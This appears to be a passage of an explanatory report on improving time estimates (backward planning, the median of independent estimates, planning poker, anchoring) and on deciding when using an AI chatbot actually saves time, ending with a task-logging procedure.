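People seem to estimate better when they are asked first about an ideal case, with no interruptions or surprises, and then about the most likely case. In a study of software professionals, this raised the "most likely" estimates by 30% and made them more realistic. When people are asked only one of these questions, they tend to give nearly the same answer whichever one it is.

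### Planning backwards from the goal

In backward planning, a person starts with the finished task and works out what has to happen just before each step until they reach the present. Wiese and colleagues tested it in four experiments. In the first, 232 students imagined getting ready for an 8 p.m. date and filled in a timeline, some working back from 8 p.m. and others forward from 2 p.m. Those who worked backward expected to be ready later than those who worked forward.

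In the fourth experiment, 187 people made plans for real projects, such as painting a canvas or writing an essay. Two weeks later, 125 of them reported that they had finished. The table shows how many days before the deadline they expected to finish and how many days before the deadline they actually finished.

| Direction of planning | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
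| Forwards | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| No instruction | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

People who planned backwards had almost no average bias, though their predictions may not have been the only reason. They predicted finishing only 0.18 days later than people who received no instruction, but they actually finished 0.85 days earlier. That difference in actual times could be due to chance, and Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to the predictions. The comparison also leaves out everyone who hadn't finished, who probably made some of the worst predictions.

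Backward planning did not change how many hours of work people expected, but those estimates were already accurate on average: people predicted 17.4 hours and reported 17.3. The method may help someone predict whether they will finish by Friday, but there is no sign that it helps them judge whether using a tool would take less time than doing the work themselves.

### Combining independent estimates

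Several people can estimate the same task separately and take the median. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates, because if the truth is above the median, every estimate below the median is further away, and vice versa. When 12 students guessed the height of the Royal Palace in Oslo, which is 25 metres, their answers ranged from 10 to 370 metres. The median was 26.5 metres and the mean about 67.

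Discussing an estimate can make it more or less accurate. Groups of students became more optimistic than individuals, possibly because they talked mainly about how they would succeed. Groups of software professionals became more realistic, because together they thought of more of the work the project would need. A method called *planning poker* combines individual estimates with discussion. Everyone writes an estimate on a card, and they all show their cards at once. The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasoning, and the group estimates again. In one software company, this reduced the median error from 50% to 33%.

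People should write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's, because a warning won't protect them from anchoring on a number they have already heard. In one experiment, software professionals heard an explanation of anchoring and were told that the next question was meant to mislead them. Some were then asked whether they wrote more than one line of code an hour, and others whether they wrote fewer than 200. The first group later estimated their productivity at 12 lines an hour, and the second at 35.

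Combining estimates removes errors that differ between people but not errors they share. Before METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine-learning experts both expected AI to cut the developers' time by almost 40%, but it slowed them down. The median of all their predictions would have been just as wrong. A team that has never timed its use of a tool can't make up for that by asking more people for estimates.

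### Why correcting one estimate can make a choice worse

These methods all aim to improve a single estimate, but a decision to delegate depends on the difference between two. If a person's errors in the two estimates cancel out, correcting only one can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 65 with a tool, and the person underestimates both by 20 minutes. They will still correctly judge that working by hand is faster. If they correct only the estimate for working by hand, the tool will wrongly seem 15 minutes faster.

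| | Own time | Assisted time | Predicted saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As believed at first | 40 | 45 | −5 | Work alone |
| Own time corrected | 60 | 45 | 15 | Use the tool |
| Both corrected | 60 | 65 | −5 | Work alone |

The person chose correctly when both estimates were wrong, but chose incorrectly after learning how long the task takes by hand. This could easily happen in practice, because people are more likely to have records of their own work than of work with a new tool. Listing the parts of a job can have the same effect. If someone lists every step of writing a report but thinks of the alternative as "ask the chatbot", only the estimate for writing it themselves goes up.

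Raising the estimates for working alone and for working with a chatbot by the same factor can make the predicted saving less accurate. In the main experiment on short tasks, people expected to need 99 seconds alone and 43 with the chatbot, but the true averages were 94 and 86. A person who has read about the planning fallacy might add 50% to both estimates. That would raise the predicted saving from 56 seconds to 84, when the true saving was about eight. Doubling only the estimate for working with the chatbot would have lowered the predicted saving to about 13 seconds.

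For short tasks like these, the estimate to correct is therefore the assisted time, and the smaller study by Yu and colleagues also suggests this. Other kinds of work may need a different correction. For example, someone who gave up on an early AI tool may now overestimate the assisted time instead.

### A procedure for a person or a team

People can find out which correction they need by keeping a small log of both methods. This is a simpler version of the research protocol in the previous section:

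1. Choose a kind of task that comes up often, such as summarizing reports, and decide what counts as finished.
2. Before each task, write down how long it would take by hand and how long it would take with the tool.
3. Toss a coin to choose the method. Time the work, including instructions, checking and any later repairs.
4. After about 20 tasks, divide the total actual time by the total predicted time, separately for each method.
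5. Multiply future predictions by these two ratios before comparing them.
6. When the tool changes, repeat the exercise with a new sample.

Suppose someone expects to take 600 minutes to summarize ten reports by hand and takes 660. They expect to take 250 minutes to summarize ten others with a chatbot and take 450. The work took 1.1 times as long as expected by hand and 1.8 times as long with the chatbot. If they expect the next report to take 50 minutes by hand and 30 with the chatbot, multiplying by these ratios gives 55 and 54 minutes. The expected saving on that report falls from 20 minutes to 1, so they can choose whichever method they find less tiring or trust more. On average, the reports summarized with the chatbot still took 21 minutes less than those summarized by hand.

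A log of 20 tasks can reveal only large differences. If the times for each method typically vary by 20 minutes from one report to the next, the measured saving has a margin of error of about 19 minutes either way. A team of ten who each log 20 tasks would reduce this to about six minutes, though their average could hide that the tool helps some of them and slows others down. Logging also takes time, and people will sometimes have to use the slower method because of the coin flip, so the test is worthwhile only for tasks that people do often.

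Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently not the whole. People made better choices in the reminder game after writing down predictions and seeing the results, and past records have improved forecasts for construction projects. METR has used random assignment to measure how much time AI saves developers, but not to teach them when to use AI. The separate ratios follow from the arithmetic of the choice, and nobody seems to have tested whether people who calculate them delegate better.

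There is also no tested rule for how often to repeat the exercise. A new version of a tool changes how long a task takes with the tool but not how long it takes by hand, so old records of unaided work remain useful unless the person's skill has changed. The new sample should include some tasks the person has kept doing by hand because the old version did them badly. Otherwise they won't find out whether the new version does them well.
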